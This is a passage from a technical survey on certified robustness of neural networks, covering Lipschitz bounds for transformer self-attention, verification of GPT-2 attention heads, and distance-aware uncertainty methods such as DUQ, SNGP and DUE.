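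*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* suggests that generated pictures may help because they are easier to classify on average, which lets training focus on large margins instead of hard cases. It is unclear where the benefit ends, because Prach and Lampert found that their trend continued as they added generated pictures. Small differences between results need careful interpretation. Altstidl and colleagues report that a new random seed or a different learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, as much as BRONet's lead over LiResNet on CIFAR-10.

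### Robustness without a proof

Adversarial training places no constraint on a network's design and produces no certificates, so its results show how hard robustness is when no proof is required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained such networks at a much larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million different generated images. Brau and colleagues still listed this as the best empirical result in 2026.

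The best certified accuracy that Altstidl and colleagues obtained for the same ℓ∞ ball was 41.78%. That network classified 54.75% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.68% for the adversarially trained network. Better attacks may narrow the 32-point gap under attack, but the certified design does reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula to their training runs to predict what further scaling would bring:

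loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best network used. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, and it assumes today's training methods. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs more efficient methods.

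The predicted limit is below 100% partly because some attacked pictures no longer show what their label says. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had misclassified. By the group's criteria, 727 were no longer valid examples of their class, and many of those clearly showed something else. People would score about 90% on average, assuming they would also have recognised every picture that the network got right. The study is small, but it suggests that invariance errors already matter at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a common target for certified networks. The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows much smaller changes.

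### Smoothing and exact verification

Randomized smoothing achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet years before LipNeXt. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that their smoothed classifiers reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. LipNeXt reaches 22.4% at radius 1, and its 41.2% at radius 36/255 is lower than the 49% that smoothing reached at more than three times that radius.

Smoothing is far slower. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image, and at that rate certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about two months on one processor. Hu and colleagues note that most studies of smoothing therefore test at most 1,000 images. They also argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out where security is critical. That seems too strict, because smoothing's chance of error is known and can be reduced with more samples, whereas nobody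 has yet measured how rounding affects LipNeXt's own certificates.

Exact verifiers can work on networks not designed for certification, but they don't scale as far. The 2026 verification competition includes a classifier with 138 million parameters, which has been one of its benchmarks since 2022. The classifier's size is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The competition's two CIFAR-100 networks are close to ResNet-18, a small standard design. That benchmark originally had four models, but its organisers dropped two to make it less complex.

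The benchmark for transformers is even smaller. Ladner and colleagues explain that its designers cut the number of layers and attention heads because vision transformers are so hard to verify. The designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the problems allow changes of at most 1/255 to each colour value. The designers left out pictures that a basic method could certify, so the problems are harder than average for networks of this size, but the networks are still far smaller and less capable than a frontier model.

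### Two readings of the record

This record can look discouraging to people who hope to prove that advanced AI systems are safe. Local robustness is about the simplest property to ask of a classifier, since it concerns one answer and changes too faint to see. After more than a decade of work, the best deterministic method certifies 41.2% of ImageNet pictures when each colour value may change, on average, by less than a tenth of a grey level. On this view, proofs about how a general-purpose model behaves on inputs that nobody can list are much further away.

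A more hopeful reading is that engineering problems limited earlier progress and that LipNeXt has removed some of them. The earlier networks were small because their matrix operations required a lot of computation and were unstable in low precision. With those problems solved, a network more than twenty times larger trained successfully, and certified accuracy kept rising with width. The field has also had little computing power compared with frontier laboratories. Altstidl and colleagues ran every experiment on a single graphics processor, and the largest LipNeXt used sixteen. A decade of work at that scale is little evidence of what a large programme could do.

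Adversarially trained networks had none of the engineering problems of Lipschitz-bounded ones, since they used ordinary designs and far more data, but they still misclassified a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack. So part of the difficulty lies in robustness itself, and better certification methods won't remove it. The rest comes from requiring a proof. Better engineering has clearly reduced that part, which is good reason for hope, but the gain from each doubling of parameters is still small, so more parameters alone are unlikely to be enough.

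Neither reading applies directly to language models. LipNeXt has two billion parameters but no self-attention, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Some safety properties may also be easier to prove than an unchanged label, since they may allow the output to vary in harmless ways.

The most informative next experiment would be to train LipNeXt on a very large set of captioned images, which Hu and colleagues leave for future work. If a lack of data now limits certified accuracy, the gain per doubling should rise well above the 1.3 points seen on ImageNet. If the gain stays about the same, the discouraging reading becomes much harder to dismiss.

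## Self-attention with a known Lipschitz bound

A margin certificate for a frontier model would need a Lipschitz bound for the whole transformer. Self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, makes such a bound hard to find.

An attention head receives n tokens as vectors x₁, …, xₙ. It multiplies each one by three learned matrices to get a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. For token i, it then scores every token j by multiplying i's query with j's key:

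s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √k,

where k is the number of entries in a query. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values:

P_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il),  y_i = Σ_j P_ij W_V x_j.

A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their combined output to the layer's input. This addition is called a residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and it also has a residual connection.

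### Why no bound covers every input

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. To see why, take two tokens that are single numbers, u and t, and let all three matrices equal 1. The output for the first token is then a weighted average of u and t, in which t has weight 1 / (1 + exp(u² − ut)). At u = 0 the two weights are equal, so the output is t/2.

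| Second token t | Output at u = 0 | Small change to u | New output | Output change ÷ input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 7.32 | 23 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 73.1 | 2,311 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 731 | About 231,000 |

The slope at u = 0 is 1/2 + t²/4, so it exceeds any proposed bound when t is large enough. The scores depend on the product ut, so when t is larger, the same change in u shifts the weights more, and the shifted weight multiplies a larger value. In the general proof, the variance of the tokens replaces t²/4, and this variance has no upper limit. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys still leaves the slope unbounded.

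Standard dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound because it multiplies one input by another, not because it uses softmax. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that when the scores change, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes, however many tokens there are.

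### A bound for inputs of limited size

In practice, transformers rescale every token before attention, so the inputs cannot grow without limit. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token is longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of a head is at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n), with A = W_Kᵀ W_Q / √k.

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For masked attention, which text generators use so that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. In both cases, the bound grows with the square root of the sequence length.

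The square root arises when every token gives nearly all its attention weight to the same token. If that token moves by δ, all n outputs move by about δ, so the combined distance is about √n · δ. Castin and colleagues also proved a lower bound for unmasked attention. If W_V leaves vectors unchanged, the worst-case amplification at any practical sequence length is at least √(n − 1)/2, or about 500 for a million tokens. They constructed worst-case inputs for trained models and measured the predicted growth.

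Ordinary text is less extreme. On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news collection, the measured constant mostly grew like the fourth root of the length, so a text 100 times as long would have a constant about three times as large. But in trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the constant sometimes grew faster than the square root of the length, apparently because longer passages also produced token vectors with larger norms.

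Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on length, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖R²). They estimate that a quantity no larger than ‖A‖R² is on the order of 100 to 1,000 in the trained language models GPT-2 and BERT, so the factor is at least about 10^86. Dividing a layer by that number to make it 1-Lipschitz would leave it almost unable to respond to its input. Even the square-root bound is about 3,500 times ‖W_V‖ for a single head when ‖A‖R² = 100 and there are 100 tokens. Luo and colleagues collect several such local bounds, all of which depend on how large the inputs may be.

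Rescaling the tokens is also hard to bound. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is close to zero, and a tiny change to the token can change the result a lot. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *LipsFormer* that LayerNorm is not Lipschitz, while Kim and colleagues state that it is. The disagreement probably comes from a small number ε that software adds under the square root. With ε included, the Lipschitz constant is at most about 1/√ε times the layer's learned scale, or 316 times that scale at the common setting of ε = 0.00001. This bound is finite, but a deep transformer applies LayerNorm dozens of times, and the bounds of successive layers multiply.

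### Replacing the parts that have no bound

Kim and colleagues changed the scoring rule. In their version, a token's weight depends on the squared distance between query and key:

P_ij is proportional to exp(−‖W_Q x_i − W_K x_j‖² / √k).

A distant token now gets almost no weight. In the two-token example with t = 10, the second token's weight at u = 0 is about e^(−100), and moving u by 0.1 changes the output by about 0.1.

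Distance-based self-attention has this Lipschitz bound only if W_Q and W_K are the same matrix. Each token is then at distance zero from itself, so no other token can get more weight than the token itself. The head must also compute its values from the same projection of the tokens. Otherwise, it could average parts of the tokens that don't affect the distances. The resulting ℓ2 bound grows slightly faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens, but it holds for inputs of any magnitude.

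Attention with a known Lipschitz bound performed modestly worse than standard attention in a small test on predicting the next character of English text. With a fixed learning rate, a two-layer transformer had a test loss of 1.061 with standard attention, 1.168 with squared-distance attention, and 1.246 when each squared-distance attention block was also divided by its ℓ∞ bound. Adding layers made up most of the difference. The version with the division reached 1.029 with 16 layers, while the best standard model reached 1.017 with eight. Standard models with more than ten layers failed to train.

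Kim and colleagues wanted invertible attention blocks, so they did not bound the whole network. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double a change in its input. Sixteen such blocks can multiply the change by 2^16, or 65,536, not counting the effect of the feed-forward networks.

LipsFormer goes further and replaces four parts of the transformer:

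- CenterNorm takes the place of LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so its constant is close to 1.
- Cosine attention rescales queries, keys and values to a length of at most 1 before using them, which keeps the scores within a fixed range.
- Weighted residual connections multiply each block's output by a small learned number before adding it to the input.
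- A different starting point for the weights limits how far each matrix stretches vectors at first.

Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer to train stably, and it did. Two versions reached 82.7% and 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet without the gradual increase in learning rate that transformers usually need. The best LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. But LipsFormer does not limit its weight matrices after training starts, so it is not a certified network and gives no useful certified radius.

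Cosine attention can also have a very large constant. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small ε to each squared length, and the bound contains 1/√ε. A later group rebuilt LipsFormer for text with ε = 10⁻⁶, and one term of its bound for a single attention block is about 390 million times the stretching factor of W_K. The group set N to 128, the size of an attention head, but Qi and colleagues use N for the number of tokens, so the bound for a long text should be larger still. The official code sets ε to zero, which may rule out a finite bound.

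Two designs for image models aim directly at certificates. *CertViT* (2023) starts from a trained vision transformer and alternates between a step that lowers its Lipschitz bound and one that preserves its accuracy. *LipShiFT* (2025) builds on ShiftViT, which has the layout of a vision transformer but moves channels between neighbouring positions instead of using attention, much as LipNeXt does. LipShiFT therefore avoids having to bound attention, but it cannot vary what it combines according to the input's content, an ability that language models rely on heavily.

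### Training a language model under a fixed bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt LipsFormer, kept the weights of their language models within fixed limits throughout training. Their largest model had 145 million parameters.

The method depends on the optimiser. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. The common optimiser AdamW can raise a weight matrix's largest singular value by an unpredictable amount in one step. Muon, a newer optimiser, reshapes each update so that all the update's singular values are about equal. The learning rate η therefore limits how much a step can add to any singular value of the weights, and a correction of known strength after each step can keep them all below a chosen cap.

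One such correction, the spectral soft cap, applies two simple operations to a weight matrix W:

W ← W − α W Wᵀ W, then W ← W + α W Wᵀ W.

Each operation acts on every singular value separately. The first turns σ into σ − ασ³, and the second turns the result s into s + αs³. Together they shrink large values noticeably and hardly change small ones. For example, with a cap of 1 and a learning rate η = 0.01, the required α is about 0.058. A singular value that a step has pushed to 1.01 returns to 1, while one of 0.5 falls only to 0.4997. Finding the smallest sufficient α requires solving a fourth-degree equation, which a computer can do whenever the learning rate changes.

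An older correction, spectral normalization, divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, so it also shrinks directions that were already within the limit. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, both corrections gave lower losses at a given Lipschitz bound with Muon than the usual methods did with AdamW. A small CIFAR-10 network with a bound of 15.2 reached 45% accuracy, the same as one with a bound of 7,619, and attacks had to make larger changes to fool it.

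For the transformer, Newhouse and colleagues removed LayerNorm and scaled the attention scores by 1/k instead of 1/√k. They also replaced the ordinary residual connection with a weighted average. With 24 connections, each outputs 23/24 of its input plus 1/24 of the block's output, so if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the connection does too. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next token of internet text.

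| Model | Cap on singular values | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| LipsFormer, rebuilt for text | None | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

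The two most widely quoted bounds, 10 and 10^264, both come from spectral normalization. Soft capping with a cap of 8 gave slightly better accuracy and a smaller bound. The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text.

The fall to 21.2% understates how much worse the model with a bound of 10 performs. Its loss of 5.05 means it gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. On a much easier task, predicting the next character of Shakespeare, a two-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

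### The radius that these bounds certify

Newhouse and colleagues do not report certified radii, but the margin certificate gives an estimate. They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is its ℓ2 length divided by the square root of its number of entries, and they measure a change to the input by the token that moves most. If the same measure applies to the final scores, and m is the gap between the two highest, no token can overtake the winner as long as each embedding moves by less than

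m / (√(2V) · K),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With V = 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, √(2V) is 316.

At a margin of 10 and K = 10^264, the radius is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate covers no change that this format can represent. With K = 10, the radius is 0.003. Each embedding in these models has an RMS size of 1, so replacing a token with an unrelated one is a change of about 1.4. Certifying that replacement would require a margin of about 4,500, far more than language models usually produce. The global bound therefore provides no useful guarantee about typed text, even for the model that lost nearly half its accuracy.

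A usable certificate would also need to account for numerical error. The spectral normalization routine let matrix norms exceed their caps by about 10%, so a proof would have to use the measured norms. The models also multiplied matrices in an 8-bit format, which rounds far more coarsely than the 16-bit format used for LipNeXt.

### How a small activation can go with a vast bound

A bound of 10^264 comes from assuming the worst case at every layer and multiplying the results, so it does not mean that the model is that sensitive.

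The calculation first bounds how large the activations, the numbers passed between layers, can become. With a cap of 16, a feed-forward block can multiply the size of its input by 16 × 16 / 1.1289, or about 227, where 1.1289 is a scaling factor in its activation function. An attention block can multiply it by 16 × 16 / 3, or about 85. After averaging with the residual connection, these factors fall to about 10.4 and 4.5. Across twelve blocks of each kind, the activations could in principle grow by a factor of about 10^20. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160.

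The second stage is worse, because the Lipschitz bound of attention contains a product of two activation sizes, just as the slope in the two-token example contained t². By the last attention block, this product could be about 10^39. The bound for the network multiplies one such factor for every attention block, so the total reaches hundreds of digits. With a cap of 1, the activations cannot grow, every block has a constant of about 1, and most of the bound of 10 comes from scaling the scores by 8 at the end.

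An input would reach the calculated limit only if, at every layer, it lined up with the direction that the layer's matrix stretches most, which real inputs evidently don't do. But small activations don't prove that a model is robust, because a number that never exceeds 160 can still jump from 0 to 160 after a tiny change to the input. The activations were also measured on ordinary text, and an attacker may find text that behaves differently. The true constant lies between the sensitivity that attacks can demonstrate and 10^264. Tighter methods for combining layers exist, but Newhouse and colleagues leave them for future work.

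### Bounding attention near one input

A different approach leaves a trained transformer unchanged and bounds its output only near one input. Two kinds of bound propagation can do this.

Linear bound propagation encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines over the range of values it may receive. It then works backwards through the network, combining these lines into two linear functions of the input, one above the output and one below. CROWN is the standard version, and α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

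Zonotopes can represent values that vary together. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and several directions, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. Two values that are always equal and lie between 0 and 1 can both be written as 0.5 + 0.5e, with the same unknown e, so their difference is exactly 0. Attention uses products and exponentials, which do not preserve this form, so the verifier must add new unknowns to cover the approximation error.

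Neither method guarantees how close its bound is to the true value. Ataei set out to provide that guarantee for a single attention head. The task is to find the largest value the head's output can take along one chosen direction when every token can vary within a small set around its actual value.

### Which cases are hard

Ataei proves that this task is NP-hard even with only two tokens, if both vary in boxes and one of them is the query. The proof encodes max-cut in the score between the tokens. Max-cut is the NP-hard problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each coordinate of a token sits at one end of its range or the other, which represents the group a point is in, and the product of query and key counts the links.

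Approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an error below 1/200 of the output's range once the score can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Scores often vary this much in trained models, so any fast verifier will give loose bounds on some heads of this kind.

The task becomes easy if the query is fixed. Let h_j be the value of token j along the chosen direction. The output is then Σ exp(s_j) h_j / Σ exp(s_j), and it can reach a level λ only if

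Σ_j exp(s_j) · (h_j − λ) ≥ 0

for some permitted input. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only, so a program can maximise the terms separately and add the results. It then adjusts λ until the total is exactly zero. That λ is the true worst case, and the tokens that produce it are the best possible attack.

Lists of permitted substitutes are also easy to handle, because the program can repeat this calculation for each candidate query. The 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 3.7 quadrillion versions, but finding the exact worst case for one head requires computing only about 700 scores between pairs of candidates.

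### Conic certificates on GPT-2

When the query varies within a ball or box, Ataei uses a conic programming relaxation, an easier problem that can be solved efficiently and whose solution is never below the true maximum. A simpler certificate would find the range of each attention weight and each value, then combine the most favourable ends. But a change that raises a token's weight may lower its value, so there may be no input that produces that combination, and the certificate can overestimate the maximum. The relaxation avoids most of this error by treating the products of weights and token changes as additional variables and constraining them jointly.

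The simpler certificate's error shrinks in proportion to the radius. The distance the output can move shrinks at the same rate, so the error stays a fixed share of that distance. The conic certificate's error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius divides the error by four. Ataei proves that this rate cannot be improved for this relaxation.

Ataei compared the methods on all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, using five short prompts and a position where each head reads five tokens. Each token could move by a small percentage of its length. The table gives the median error as a share of the distance the output can actually move.

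| Query | Permitted change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When the query is fixed, the errors are exact because the true worst case is known. When the query varies, Ataei measured the errors against the best attack found, so they may be slightly too large.

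The conic certificate is more precise than CROWN but much slower. It took a median of 10 seconds per head with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one, while CROWN took one or two hundredths of a second. For heads with 13 input tokens instead of five, the median solving time rose to 382 seconds. At that rate, bounding one direction of every head at a single position would take about 15 hours, and the matrix in the calculation grows with the number of tokens. The matrix would grow more slowly in a sparser version, but Ataei has not measured how much accuracy that version loses.

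Part of CROWN's error comes from handling one operation at a time. In this model, LayerNorm computes a variance over 768 coordinates. If a token moves within a ball of radius ρ, one coordinate can move by ρ only if the others stay still. A method that bounds each coordinate separately lets all of them move by ρ at once, and so overestimates the curved part of the variance by a factor of 767. Adjusting the slopes does not remove this error. Ataei also tested CROWN on whole GPT-2 layers after subtracting the best linear approximation. The median predicted overestimate for the remainder was 140.

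### From one head to a whole model

A bound on one head limits how far that head can push the result in one direction. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks, and each layer's input depends on what the earlier layers have changed. A proof for the whole model would have to enclose every possible output of the first layer in a set, use that set as the input to the second, and so on through the last layer. The error that each layer adds enlarges the next layer's set, and attention scores are very sensitive to the size of that set. With a varying query, the conic certificate is in its accurate range only when tokens move by less than about 0.4% of their length. At 1%, 94% of the cases tested fell in a range where every method was loose on artificial examples. Ataei lists certification through many layers as the first direction for further work.

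The permitted changes also differ greatly from edits to a prompt. They apply to the normalised vectors that a head reads, and replacing a word usually changes such a vector by far more than 1% of its length. Exact results for listed substitutions cover real words, but only in the first layer, where each vector depends on one word and its position. In later layers, every vector mixes information from several words, so a short list of substitutes per word no longer gives a short list of vectors per token.

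## Distance-aware uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A certificate covers inputs close to one the model has already received. Models also have to handle out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in their training data. It would help if a model's confidence fell as inputs became less familiar, but ordinary classifiers do not reliably behave this way. Since 2020, several groups have tried to produce this behavior with Lipschitz constraints similar to those used in the margin certificate.

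### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose each input is a single number x, with training examples of class A near −1 and those of class B near 1. Suppose also that a classifier's score for B minus its score for A is 4x. At x = 1, softmax turns this difference into a probability of 98% for B. At x = 100, far from every example, the probability is even closer to 100%. The classifier's confidence depends on the input's distance from the boundary between the classes, which is at 0, not on its distance from the data. ReLU networks have the same problem. Far enough along any straight line, such a network is linear, so the gaps between scores usually keep growing and the confidence approaches 100%.

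Averaging several networks helps detect unfamiliar inputs only where their predictions differ. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points. Its members all learned nearly the same boundary, so the ensemble was uncertain along that boundary and confident everywhere else.

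Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with the distance between the input and the training data. They justify this goal by supposing that nature may assign any label at all to an unfamiliar input. To keep the worst-case error as low as possible, a model with K classes should then predict

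p(y | x) = P(familiar) · p_model(y | x) + P(unfamiliar) · 1/K.

A classifier should trust what it has learned on familiar inputs and spread its probability evenly on unfamiliar ones, so it has to estimate how familiar each input is. This rule is based on a pessimistic assumption about how nature labels unfamiliar inputs. In a later, fuller account, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede that a classifier trained on trucks can sensibly favour "truck" when it receives a pickup truck.

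Their formal definition uses the average distance to the training examples, which is misleading when the data form separate clusters. If half the examples are at −10 and half at 10, an input at 0 has an average distance of 10, but so does an input at 10, in the middle of a cluster. The relevant distance is the one to the nearest examples, and existing detectors depend mostly on that.

### Feature collapse and bi-Lipschitz maps

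Since pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, these detectors compare features, the values in a network's last hidden layer. This works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. In feature collapse, the network gives quite different inputs the same or nearly the same features, and no later calculation can distinguish them.

Ordinary training encourages feature collapse because a classifier can discard information that doesn't help separate its classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a task with two input values in which only the sign of the first affects the label. If the second value is 1,000, hundreds of times larger than usual, a good classifier may ignore it. Ignoring it is a mistake if the value is a medical reading but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet, and the training labels don't show which case applies.

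An upper Lipschitz bound does not prevent collapse, since a network that gives every input the same features satisfies any upper bound. Luo and colleagues prove a less extreme case: a matrix with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 can erase whole directions if its output has fewer dimensions than its input. Preventing collapse takes a lower bound as well. A map h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive numbers a and b such that, for all inputs x and x′,

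a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖.

Residual connections offer a way to get both bounds. A residual layer computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g is the layer's branch. If g has a Lipschitz constant of c, then g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most c · ‖x − x′‖. In the worst case this difference points against x − x′ and shortens it, and in the best case it points the same way. One layer therefore multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, and L layers by a factor between

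(1 − c)^L and (1 + c)^L.

With c = 0.5 and L = 10, the range is 0.001 to 58. The features of two very different pictures could be a thousand times closer together than the pictures are, so the lower guarantee is weak even in a shallow network. With c = 0.1 the range narrows to 0.35 to 2.6, but each layer then hardly changes its input, and the network learns less. At c = 1 the lower bound is zero, because the branch can be g(x) = −x, which cancels the input completely.

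The theorem also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, but image networks usually have fewer. A common CIFAR-10 design reduces 3,072 colour values to 640 features, and any continuous map that does this sends some different inputs to the same point. The network could still preserve distances among natural pictures, which occupy a small part of pixel space, but this theorem does not prove that it does.

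### DUQ, SNGP and DUE

DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns one central point, or centroid, for each class. It multiplies the features by a separate matrix for each class and computes

K_c = exp(−D_c / 2σ²),

where D_c is the mean squared difference between the result and the centroid of class c. The class with the highest K_c wins, and a low winning value marks the input as unfamiliar. At the usual setting of σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives 0.61, and one of 0.3 gives 0.01. During training, each centroid follows a moving average of its class's features.

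To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows when the sum of the K_c values responds either too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. However, it only requires a response in one direction, so the network may still not respond to changes in the other 3,071 independent directions of a CIFAR-10 image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

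Researchers score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. In a standard test, they train a network on CIFAR-10 and use SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the unfamiliar inputs. DUQ scored 0.927 with the penalty and 0.861 without it, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and made training almost four times slower. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that on larger tasks, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality until spectral normalization replaced the penalty.

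SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), from Liu and colleagues, uses spectral normalization from the start and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between an input and the training examples, and gives each prediction a variance. SNGP measures the similarity of two feature vectors as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them. With one noise-free example and a starting variance of 1, the variance at distance d from the example is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

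An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, so SNGP approximates it:

1. At each training step, spectral normalization scales down every weight matrix whose estimated stretching factor exceeds a chosen cap.
2. The output layer multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix, adds random offsets and takes cosines. This gives a list Φ of 1,024 numbers, and the class scores are weighted sums of them.
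3. In the last pass through the data, the program adds up how precisely the examples determine those weights. Inverting the resulting matrix gives Σ, the remaining uncertainty about the weights.
4. For a new input, the variance is v = ΦᵀΣΦ. The network divides its scores by √(1 + πv/8) before applying softmax.

If v is about 20, step 4 divides the scores by three. With two classes, a lead of 6, which gives 99.8% confidence, becomes a lead of 2, which gives 88%. The whole calculation takes one run of the network.

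The cosines introduce a weakness, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates on a one-dimensional problem. SNGP's output layer was very uncertain in a gap in the data when trained on a thousand examples, but as certain there as anywhere else when trained on a million. This happens because the layer has a fixed number of weights, and enough data determine them almost exactly, wherever the data lie.

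Their own method, DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), summarises the training set by a few points in feature space (ten for CIFAR-10). The points start at positions found by clustering the features of a sample of training pictures, and training then adjusts them together with the network. Unlike the cosine approximation, this one remains uncertain in places without data, however large the training set is.

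The 2021 paper also shows that putting a Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained network makes collapse more likely. The Gaussian process's training loss contains the logarithm of the determinant of the similarity matrix. For two examples with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which falls to zero as their features coincide, so training can lower the loss by moving features together. DUE counters this with residual connections and spectral normalization. It also constrains batch normalization, a rescaling step that SNGP does not constrain. In ordinary trained networks, batch normalization had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12.

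Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well models trained on CIFAR-10 could detect SVHN images as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.958 for DUE, 0.940 for both SNGP and DUQ, 0.932 for an ordinary network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE took only about 3% longer to train than the ordinary network. They also tested DUE on a medical benchmark of about 750 cases, where the task is to predict how much a treatment would help. When DUE passed the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty to an expert, its error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it picked the 10% at random.

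### What the Lipschitz constraint contributes

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP's two changes separately in 2022. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary network | Constraint only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, after training on CIFAR-10 | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| House numbers, after training on CIFAR-100 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
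| CIFAR-100 pictures, after training on CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| Requests that none of a chatbot's 150 services covers | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| DNA from unknown kinds of bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

On images, nearly all of the gain comes from the Gaussian process, and the constraint adds little or nothing. One possible reason is that every image network in this comparison already had residual connections, which carry the input forward and may prevent most of the collapse by themselves. Liu and colleagues cite a supporting analysis in which residual networks roughly preserved distances for the coarse features of an image.

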